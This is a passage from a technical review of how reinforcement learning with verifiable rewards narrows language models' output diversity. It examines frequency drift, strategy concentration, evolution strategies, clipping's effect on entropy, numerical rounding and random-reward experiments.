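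One outcome can start out more likely than another with the same reward because more paths lead to it. In a smaller experiment, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with 35 paths to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, and rewarded both outcomes equally. The policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples reached A, despite an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the two outcomes kept similar frequencies, although the policy still settled on a few paths to each. Similarly, a language model may be likely to use a method that can be worded in many ways, even if no single wording is likely.

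### When no answer starts ahead

If two correct answers have exactly the same probability, the average drift between them is zero. Lochab and colleagues tested whether collapse still occurs. They trained a small softmax policy over 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each of three starting ratios among the correct outputs.

| Starting ratio | Winner across five seeds | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
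|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first output in three, the second in one, the third in one | Not reported |

The total probability of correct outputs stayed high in every case, so the policies lost variety without losing accuracy. When the correct answers started with equal probability, the winner was random. Nine correct rollouts split evenly among three answers only 8.5% of the time, and eight can't split evenly at all. One answer therefore almost always takes a small lead in the first batch, and the drift then enlarges that lead.

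In the other two starts, a lead as small as 1.5 to 1.2 was enough to produce the same winner in all five runs, although the reward did not distinguish between the outputs. A habit that a trained model shows under every random seed may therefore reflect the starting model's preferences rather than the reward.

Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison captures the role of early luck but understates the effect of training. In a standard Pólya urn, each colour's expected share stays constant, and the actual shares settle at a random mixture. Under an ordinary policy gradient, early luck also matters, but probability systematically shifts towards whichever answer is already most likely.

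Removing the drift would not be enough to preserve variety. With a natural gradient, the sampled counts still fluctuate, so the log-ratio changes at random. The objective scores all correct answers equally and has no term that would restore the ratio. Over a long enough run, chance alone could make a correct answer too rare to sample. The case for blaming the objective is stronger here, because only a change to the objective would pull the ratio back.

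### Methods are rarely exact ties

The argument so far assumes that the competing answers earn equal rewards, which is true of two correct responses but usually not of two solution methods. If the model's algebraic solutions succeed 90% of the time and its geometric ones 80%, algebra earns more reward on average. Even a natural gradient then shifts the log-ratio towards algebra by $0.1\eta$ at every step, and these shifts accumulate. Lochab and colleagues avoid this case by giving every strategy they count as correct the same advantage.

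The reward and the frequency effect can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose the model uses geometry 60% of the time and algebra 20%, with the same success rates, and always fails in the remaining 20%. Overall accuracy is then 66%, which gives geometry an advantage of 0.14 and algebra an advantage of 0.24. The formula of Sinha and colleagues gives

$$
0.6\times0.14-0.2\times0.24=0.036,
$$

so an ordinary gradient step initially increases the lead of the less reliable method. The exact gradient would eventually reverse this. As overall accuracy approaches 80%, geometry's advantage falls to zero while algebra's remains positive. But if algebra has become too rare to appear in the rollouts by then, the trainer may not see its higher success rate.

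Knowing which method won does not cleanly show why it won. When the more reliable method wins, the reward may be responsible, or that method may have been more common at the start. To separate these causes, a test has to vary the starting frequencies while holding the success rates fixed, or the other way round.

### A theorem about strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, extend the argument from separate answers to responses that share a neural network's weights. They use the inner product of two responses' log-probability gradients to measure how much an update on one carries over to the other. They assign two responses to the same strategy if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, and both react in nearly the same way to updates on every other response examined.

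This definition refers only to training behaviour, so Huang and colleagues checked whether it matches what a reader would call a method. They collected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the methods. Pairs of solutions that shared a method had strongly positive inner products, while those with different methods had weak or negative ones.

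Their main theorem states that training concentrates almost all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. More exactly, for suitably small $\zeta$ and $\delta$, there is an early step after which one strategy has at least $1-\zeta$ of the probability, with a chance of at least $1-\delta$ over the randomness of training. The theorem fixes the grouping into strategies at the start of training and depends on these conditions:

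- The trainer uses gradient descent on GRPO, DAPO or GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, and refreshes the policy that generates rollouts at every step.
- The learning rate $\eta$, clip limit $\varepsilon$ and response length $L$ satisfy $\eta\ll\varepsilon<1\ll L\ll1/\eta\ll L^3$.
- Accuracy on the test problems stays strictly between 0 and 1 during the period the theorem covers.
- The training and test sets are large and come from the same distribution.

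The condition on length is realistic for reasoning models. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and responses of 1,000 tokens, $1/\eta$ is $10^6$, well between $L = 10^3$ and $L^3 = 10^9$. With responses of 100 tokens, $L^3$ is also $10^6$, so the condition fails. The assumption of plain gradient descent is less realistic, for the reason Jin and colleagues raised about the covariance formula.

The theorem covers a trainer that refreshes the sampling policy at every step, so its result does not depend on rollouts many updates old. This counts against the idea that narrowing requires heavy off-policy training. But the theorem does not require the strategies to earn equal rewards, so it does not establish whether the winner was arbitrary or more successful. Huang and colleagues attribute the concentration to competition between strategies during optimization and describe it as intrinsic to RLVR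 without a countermeasure.

They also connect concentration to a sudden loss of accuracy late in training. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies. This bound grows roughly as $mN^{P-\gamma}$. Here $N$ is the number of test problems, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, $P$ is accuracy, and $\gamma$ bounds how often a response to one problem happens to give another problem's correct answer. They argue that if training leaves only one strategy per problem, it eventually violates the bound and accuracy collapses. They observed such collapses with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO in Qwen and Phi models.

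This second claim is harder to reconcile with other runs. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, accuracy was still rising after 450 steps while coverage fell. Huang and colleagues allow for occasional runs without a collapse, and they exempt GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because its four answer options make $\gamma$ close to 1. So even on their account, concentration can occur without a drop in accuracy. They consider it impractical to track each strategy's probability during training, so they monitor an index of how similar the rollouts' logit gradients are. A rise in this index is consistent with concentration on one strategy but is indirect evidence for the theorem.

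### Changing the optimizer

If the update rule drives the narrowing, training on the same reward with a different optimizer should give a different result. Evolution strategies provide such a comparison. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of the method to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. One update works as follows:

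1. The trainer makes $N$ copies of the model and adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of copy $i$.
2. Each copy answers the training prompts, and the verifier scores the answers.
3. The trainer standardises the copies' rewards to obtain $z_i$, which is positive for copies that did better than average.
4. The original weights move towards the noise that helped: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i z_i\epsilon_i$.

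The method uses no gradients of token probabilities and no clipping. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compares it with GRPO at an equal computing budget. Three models were trained on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and tested on six benchmarks. A fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on harder problems and tested on four competition benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

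| Model | Pass@1: start | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution | Pass@32: start | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

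For the three models trained on GSM8K, GRPO scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Evolution strategies had a higher average pass@32 than GRPO for all four models. On GPQA, the smallest Qwen model's token entropy fell substantially during GRPO training but changed little with evolution strategies.

In *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on GSM8K. Evolution strategies typically overtook reinforcement learning at about $k=2$, and the gap grew with more samples. With enough samples, the starting Qwen2.5 models also overtook their reinforcement-learning versions, but not the versions trained with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also did better at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but there Hayes and colleagues used publicly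 available reinforcement-learning models instead of training matched ones, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

These experiments show that a correctness reward does not determine how much coverage a model loses, but they don't show that GRPO and evolution strategies would preserve different amounts of coverage at the same accuracy. A model that learns less from the reward can be expected to lose less coverage, and GRPO improved average pass@1 more than evolution strategies did for every model in the table. Evolution strategies slightly lowered pass@1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

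Runs that combined the two methods partly address this problem. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports on training that used evolution strategies for half the updates and GRPO for the other half. For the DeepSeek model, the combination gave a pass@1 of 52.3 and a pass@32 of 79.2, compared with 52.9 and 78.0 for GRPO alone, so coverage improved at nearly the same accuracy. For the Llama model, it gave a pass@1 of 46.7 and a pass@32 of 76.5, both slightly below GRPO alone.

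The comparison also doesn't establish that the sampling cycle is the cause. Before standardisation, evolution strategies estimate the gradient of the same expected reward, averaged over small random changes to the weights. As the noise shrinks, this average approaches the ordinary gradient, including its drift towards the more frequent of two correct answers. If the cycle causes narrowing, evolution strategies should therefore produce some too. Their better coverage could come from the size of the noise, slower learning, or the absence of GRPO's clip. Varying the noise while comparing models at equal pass@1 would help distinguish these explanations.

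## The case that clipping causes the narrowing

Evolution strategies differ from GRPO in several ways, including having no clip. Park and colleagues argue that clipping affects entropy in addition to the reward's effect. The upper clip lowers entropy, and the lower clip raises it. When the two limits are equal, the upper clip usually has the larger effect, so ordinary GRPO should narrow a model more than the reward alone would.

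### Rare tokens reach the limits first

Both limits are ratios, so how much a token's probability can change depends on its starting value. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ on both sides, the limits are as follows.

| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 |

If a token with positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.01, the upper clip stops training from reinforcing it further once its probability passes 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the upper clip never restrains it. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Training can therefore keep reinforcing a likely token after the clip has stopped it from reinforcing an unlikely one.

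The lower clip mostly protects rare tokens. Once failed responses have pushed the token at 0.01 below 0.008, they stop pushing it down for the rest of that batch. The token at 0.9 can also reach its lower limit, but if the other logits stay fixed, its logit must fall by 1.25, compared with 0.23 for the rare token.

Rare tokens also cross the limits when an update acts on a different token. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.99 and an update raises its logit by 0.25. Its probability rises only to 0.992, but every alternative falls to 78% of its earlier value, past the lower limit. If the logit falls by 0.25 instead, the likely token drops only to 0.987, while every alternative rises by 28%, past the upper limit. The clip blocks some later updates in the batch but does not undo these changes. A correct response no longer raises a rare token's probability if it has already risen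 past the upper limit, and a failed response no longer lowers it if it has already fallen past the lower limit.

### Three contributions to the change in entropy

Park and colleagues turn this argument into a formula by treating the clip as a change to the advantage. For a token with importance ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, the clipped objective has the same gradient as an unclipped objective with the advantage

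$$
\tilde A=A+\max(-A,0)\,\mathbf 1\{\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\}-\max(A,0)\,\mathbf 1\{\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\}.
$$

The middle term cancels a negative advantage below the lower limit, and the last term cancels a positive advantage above the upper limit. Now let

$$
S(a)=-\log\pi(a)-\mathcal H,
$$

which is positive for tokens that are less likely than average on a log scale and negative for the most likely token. Putting $\tilde A$ into the earlier covariance formula for a natural-gradient step gives

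$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx\eta\,d(s)\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E[A\,S]}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{p\,\mathbb E[\max(-A,0)\,S\mid\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}]}_{\text{lower clip}}-\underbrace{q\,\mathbb E[\max(A,0)\,S\mid\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}]}_{\text{upper clip}}\Big).
$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of times a rollout visits context $s$. For a token drawn from the current policy, $p$ is the chance that its ratio is below the lower limit, and $q$ is the chance that it is above the upper limit. The reward part equals $-\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,A)$, the quantity that Cui and colleagues hold responsible for entropy collapse. The two clipping parts are zero when no token has crossed a limit. A plain gradient step gives three parts with the same roles, but also weights each token by its own probability.

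Suppose a context has one dominant token and one alternative, which had probability 0.01 at sampling. If the alternative has risen to 0.0125 and has an advantage of +1, its $S$ is 4.31, and the upper-clip part is $-0.0125\times4.31\approx-0.054$. If it has fallen to 0.0075 and has an advantage of −1, its $S$ is 4.85, and the lower-clip part is $0.0075\times4.85\approx+0.036$. The upper clip has the larger effect here because the alternative is more probable after rising than after falling. This may be one reason the effects of equal limits don't cancel out.

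### When the signs hold

The formula alone does not determine the direction of either effect. The upper clip lowers entropy only if it mostly stops rare tokens from gaining probability. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most likely token can pass its upper limit of 0.84. If its advantage is positive, the clip then removes a gradient that would have narrowed the distribution further, which preserves entropy.

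To determine the sign of each clip's contribution, Park and colleagues introduce the **heavy-head assumption**, which is that in every context the model visits, one token has a probability of at least $1-\delta_0$. Under this assumption, a sampled token is almost always the dominant one. For a single step on one such dominant token, they prove that the lower clip's contribution cannot be negative and the upper clip's cannot be positive.

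They measured how often the assumption holds for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during training on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems.

| Training step | Top token at least 0.7 | Top token at least 0.9 | Top token at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is the relevant one because the theorem's $\delta_0$ depends on vocabulary size, and with 150,000 tokens the top token must have a probability of at least 98.7%. Among larger models before reinforcement learning, the share of contexts where the top token's probability exceeded 99% ranged from 50% for Llama3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MATH500.

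The theorem therefore covers many contexts, but they have the least entropy to lose. If the top token has probability 0.99, entropy cannot exceed about 0.18, even if the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. More open choices, such as which method to use, often fall outside the theorem.

However, the signs also match the prediction under a weaker assumption, that every token the clip stops has a probability below $e^{-\mathcal H}$. In the three-token example, this threshold is 0.45, so stopping either of the two less likely tokens still has the predicted effect. A network with random weights, whose token distribution is nearly uniform, shows almost no clipping bias, which supports the idea that the bias depends on the shape of the distribution.

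### One update with and without each clip

The derivation gives every context its own logits and uses a simple gradient step. The covariance formula relies on the same simplifications, and Jin and colleagues found that it poorly predicted measured changes in entropy. Park and colleagues therefore tested the clips directly in a real language model trained with AdamW.

They took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B at steps 120, 240 and 360 from three runs: one with ordinary clipping, one without the upper clip and one without the lower clip. Each checkpoint had two stored batches of rollouts, which gave 18 starting states and about 397,000 response tokens. They made one update from each state, in which the clip had no effect because every ratio started at 1. They then copied everything that could affect the next update, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the order of the data.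 From these copies, they ran four versions of the second update and measured entropy on the same text.

| Clips active in the second update | Entropy compared with no clipping, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Lower only | +0.54 |
| Upper only | −1.57 |
| Both | −0.94 |

The lower clip raised entropy by 0.00054 with the upper clip off and by 0.00064 with it on. The upper clip lowered entropy by 0.00157 with the lower clip off and by 0.00148 with it on. Both effects are in the predicted direction, and each changes little when the other clip is turned on.

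Because the four versions differ only in clipping, the result is good causal evidence that the effect persists with shared weights and a realistic optimizer. Park and colleagues report averages over the 18 states but no measure of spread, so it is unclear how consistent the effect was. All four versions use the same advantages, so the experiment cannot measure how much entropy the reward removes by itself.

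An effect of 0.94 thousandths is small but could accumulate. If it stayed constant, entropy would fall by 0.1 after about 107 updates. That is about seven batches in the full training runs by Park and colleagues, where 15 of the 16 updates per batch can involve clipping. The effect may not stay constant, because later updates in a batch start further from the sampling policy and clipping changes the states that follow.

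### Full training runs with correctness rewards

Entropy moved in the same directions in longer runs. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with correctness rewards, removing the upper clip raised entropy relative to ordinary clipping, and removing the lower clip reduced it. The same happened with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four competition benchmarks. The figures below are means and standard deviations across three training runs.

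| Clipping | Average pass@32 | Average mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| Lower clip off | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| Upper clip off | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper clip raised average pass@32 by 5 points without lowering average accuracy. If the runs are independent, this gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per setting. The loss from removing the lower clip is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise.

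Removing either clip also appears to make results less stable across runs, which the averages don't show. Without the upper clip, pass@32 on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On MATH500, it fell from 88.3 to 85.7, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 1.2 with ordinary clipping to 11.3, so at least one run must have done much worse than the others. Removing the lower clip increased the spread by a similar amount.

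In a wider search, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of clipping limits, pairing three values of $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.3 with five values of $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 0.1 to 0.3. Both limits affected entropy. Settings with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32, while mean@32 had no clear monotonic relationship with entropy. The correlation does not establish that higher entropy improved coverage, because the limits also affect what the model learns from each batch.

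Entropy exploded at $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.1$ for all three values of $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ but not at $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.15$, so control over entropy was not smooth across the whole grid. Park and colleagues suggest that training may have a stable and an unstable regime. A developer who tightens the lower clip to prevent collapse could therefore make entropy explode instead.

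They also acknowledge that clipping does not always determine whether entropy rises or falls. With correctness rewards, entropy fell even with only the lower clip on, when clipping should only raise it. With random rewards, the same setting did raise entropy. They attribute the difference to the suppression of incorrect reasoning, which belongs to the reward part of the decomposition. In the run with correctness rewards, that part outweighed the lower clip's contribution.

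### Older rollouts and repeated updates

The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling. If clipping contributes to collapse, taking more updates per batch should make entropy fall faster, and changing the clipping limits should change this effect.

Jin and colleagues tested both predictions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With both clipping limits at 0.2, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. This comparison alone is weak evidence about clipping, because more updates per batch also mean more gradient steps, which could speed up a collapse with any cause. But when they raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates per batch. At a given number of updates, the two sets of runs differ only in the upper limit, so the change in clipping must be why entropy rose instead of falling.

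With both limits at 0.2, going from one to four updates raised the reward on training problems. On the mathematics benchmarks, however, average mean@64 rose by less than one point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a series of open reasoning models, compares off-policy and on-policy training with the same amount of data in each update. Splitting a batch of 64 into two or four parts makes the later updates off-policy, but it also leaves less data for each update, so the on-policy runs used equally small batches. These on-policy runs avoided early entropy collapse and eventually scored higher on the tests. Increasing the off-policy batch to 256 while keeping four updates per batch did not prevent the collapse. The results suggest that the collapse comes from using old rollouts rather than from having less data per update, but they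 don't separate the effect of clipping from other effects of old rollouts.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. They trained two Qwen-3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by writing code to operate simulated apps. RLOO made one update on each full batch, so it needed no clipping. GRPO went through each batch twice in smaller parts, with both clipping limits set to 0.2.

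They report that GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, while RLOO lost considerably less. The gap was smaller at the best-scoring checkpoints, which can come well before the end of a run. The table gives the change in entropy from the starting model to those checkpoints, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, AppWorld | +4% | −64% |
| Qwen-3-32B, AppWorld | −36% | −57% |
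| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | −29% | −47% |
| Qwen-3-32B, mathematics | +28% | +40% |

RLOO preserved more entropy than GRPO in three of the four comparisons. The difference in how the two algorithms scale their advantages is unlikely to explain the gap, because LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantage estimates with GRPO's repeated, clipped updates, lost 53% of its entropy with the smaller model on AppWorld and 60% with the larger one, similar to GRPO's loss.

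Petrenko and colleagues interpret this difference in another way from Park and colleagues. They argue that repeated updates amplify the reward's effect on entropy, while the clip limits how far entropy can change. Their theorem states that

$$
(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,\mathcal H_{\text{old}}\le\mathcal H_{\text{new}}\le(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\mathcal H_{\text{old}}.
$$

The proof requires every token's ratio to stay within the limits. The clip does not ensure this, since it only removes gradients for sampled tokens that have already crossed a limit. In the earlier example, raising one logit by 0.25 moved every alternative outside the limits at once. Even if the bound held, it would permit a 20% loss of entropy with each batch, or almost 90% over ten batches. The bound is therefore consistent with the claim that clipping contributes to collapse.

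### Rounding can shift the limits

A small change in where clipping occurs may have a large effect on training. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the importance ratio. In their runs, the rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. The effect resembles setting $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ larger than $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, which favours a fall in entropy.

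They attribute the shift to an average upward bias in the rounded ratio. But for a token with a probability of about 0.01, their formula gives a bias of less than 0.01%, which is tiny compared with a limit of 20%. The coarseness of bfloat16 is a more likely explanation. Near this probability, it stores log-probabilities in steps of 1/32, so the computed ratio can change only in steps of about 3%, and some tokens end up on the wrong side of a limit.

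Rounding changed the clip's action for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Still, when Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and also trained in float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, entropy rose instead of collapsing in DAPO runs with Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld. This doesn't isolate the clip's effect, because float16 also improves gradients and reduces mismatches between the software used to sample rollouts and the software used to train on them. They found no measurable effect of output rounding on fully on-policy algorithms such as RLOO, as expected if the rounding acts through the importance ratio.

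Two groups could therefore use the same reward and stated limits but see entropy move in opposite directions because of a software default. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have come from numerical precision rather than the algorithm.

### Collapse without clipping

Removing clipping is the most direct test of whether collapse requires it. Jin and colleagues did this in a comparison of clip settings that used four updates per batch. The accuracy columns give averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The starting model's entropy was about 0.37.

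| $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Final entropy | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clip | No clip | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Every change to a single limit moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues predict. Loosening the upper clip or tightening the lower clip raised entropy, while loosening the lower clip reduced it slightly. The pattern also fits the earlier runs in which Jin and colleagues trained on only positive-advantage or only negative-advantage tokens, since only one clip was active in each run.

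But the model still lost most of its initial entropy when both clips were removed. Entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.067, about 86% of the drop seen with ordinary clipping, where it fell to 0.018. Measured in logarithms, the figure is about 56%, because the further fall from 0.067 to 0.018 is a large proportional change. Neither percentage is the exact share of the collapse due to causes other than clipping, since a model trained without clipping encounters different rollouts later on.

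These results also differ from those of Park and colleagues on how much the upper clip matters. Jin and colleagues raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28, and entropy ended above its starting level. Park and colleagues removed the upper clip, and entropy still fell. The studies used different models and training problems, and one made 4 updates per batch while the other made 16. The direction of each clip's effect seems more consistent across setups than its size, so a setting that prevents collapse in one model may not do so in another.

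Training data can also produce a deep collapse without clipping. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on smaller subsets of its roughly 17,000 problems. To make less varied subsets, they sorted the problems into 1,000 clusters of similar prompts and kept only the largest. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes.

| Training problems | Final entropy, random subset | Final entropy, clustered subset |
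|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| 5,031 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 2,538 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| 1,246 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 616 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

Training on the full dataset ended with an entropy of 0.118. Clustered subsets ended with lower entropy than random ones at every size except 5,031, but most of these differences are small, and Jin and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs. The drop at 616 problems is much larger. The subset runs and the full-dataset run they are compared with used the same settings, including one update per batch, so clipping could not have affected any of them. Even so, entropy on the smallest subsets fell close to the 0.018 reached on the full dataset with four clipped updates per batch.

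A small training set could have this effect because the model sees each problem more often, so the reward and the drift towards frequent answers act on it more times. Training on the 616 clustered problems instead of the full dataset raised mean@64 from 44.1 to 45.1 but lowered pass@64 from 74.4 to 69.6. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would not notice the loss of coverage.

When Petrenko and colleagues repeated their AppWorld experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B, the pattern reversed. Entropy collapsed under RLOO, which has no clip, but did not collapse rapidly under LOOP. They conclude that the base model's characteristics play a major role whichever algorithm trains it. This is consistent with their theory, in which on-policy training also lowers entropy when a model already gives higher probability to actions that earn more reward. Qwen 2.5 started with a success rate close to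 40% on one of the test sets, compared with less than 10% for the Qwen-3 models, but they did not test whether this difference caused the reversal.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* likewise traces collapse to a persistent imbalance between updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. Its remedy explicitly balances the two, but it makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. In its timing test, a batch took 149 seconds with one large update and 158 seconds with eight smaller ones. At least in that implementation, an on-policy comparison run takes no more time per batch than the off-policy run.

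## What happens when the reward is random

Training without the clip shows how much the policy narrows for other reasons. The opposite experiment keeps the clip but makes the reward random. Each response gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of its content, and GRPO otherwise runs as usual. No kind of response earns more than any other on average, so if the policy still narrows across repeated runs, the cause must be the algorithm.

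### What a random reward removes

When rewards are coin flips, a response's advantage averages zero regardless of its content. The covariance between log-probability and advantage, which Cui and colleagues say causes entropy collapse, therefore also averages zero.

Random rewards also stop the drift towards frequent answers. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the probabilities of two correct answers drift apart only because both answers receive more than the average reward. When a coin flip sets the reward, every answer has the same expected reward of 0.5, so none is expected to receive more than the average.

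Two of the three explanations therefore predict no steady change in entropy, at least to first order in the learning rate. Individual updates still move the policy, since one batch of random rewards may happen to favour long responses and the next short ones. To first order, these movements cancel over many batches, but the effect of clipping remains because clipping restricts rare tokens more than likely ones whatever the reward.

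### The accuracy gains that started the debate

Interest in random rewards began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy on MATH500 started at 49.4%. After 300 steps, it had risen by 29.1 points with correctness rewards and by 21.4 points with coin-flip rewards.

The probability of a reward affected how fast accuracy rose more than how much it rose. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains a reward only about 1.6% of the time, so nearly every group has zero advantages and provides no update. A probability of zero had no effect.

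The gains depended strongly on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. With random rewards, the Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code explains part of the difference. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 responses contained code, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random-reward training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%, even though the reward did not favour code. If code and plain language count as two strategies, the effective number of strategies fell from 1.91 to 1.20.

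Writing code more often probably doesn't explain the whole 21.4-point gain in accuracy. If responses with and without code had kept their original accuracies, the extra code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response by announcing a solution in Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so more code helps only a model that uses it well.

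To test whether the clip was responsible, they removed its effect in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the mini-batch to cover all the rollouts, or drawing fewer rollouts so that one mini-batch covered them. The last two leave one update per batch, so every importance ratio stays at 1 and the clip never takes effect. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy seen with clipping. However, runs without clipping varied greatly between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

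Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their original paper of June 2025. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect improved ability.

### Entropy rises or falls with the clip settings

Park and colleagues used random rewards to study entropy. In their decomposition, the reward part vanishes and leaves only the two clipping parts:

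$$
\Delta\mathcal H\approx\eta\,d(s)\,m\,\big(p\,\bar S_{\text{low}}-q\,\bar S_{\text{high}}\big).
$$

Here $m$ is the average of $\max(A,0)$, and it multiplies both parts because positive and negative advantages balance. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ are as before, and $\bar S_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar S_{\text{high}}$ are the average values of $S$ for tokens past each limit. The direction of the change depends only on which tokens have crossed a limit and how probable they are.

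Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with coin-flip rewards and averaged the results over three seeds. Entropy fell when both clipping limits were 0.2, but rose when they removed the upper clip and kept the lower one. At intermediate settings, a tighter lower clip raised entropy and a tighter upper clip reduced it, as predicted. The rewards were equally uninformative in every run, so they cannot be the reason entropy changed direction.

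Entropy also fell under equal limits in Llama3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, although Park and colleagues used tighter limits of 0.1 for OLMo because its entropy changed slowly. In the Qwen model, entropy also fell when the chance of a reward was 0.3 or 0.7, and when the reward was drawn from a normal distribution.

The theory predicts no clipping bias for a uniform policy. If all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, $-\log\pi(a)$ and $\mathcal H$ both equal $\log V$, so $S$ is zero for every token and both clipping parts disappear. To test this, Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B random weights, which make its token distribution nearly uniform, and trained it for 30 epochs. Entropy varied by less than 0.0001 with both clips active and with either one removed.

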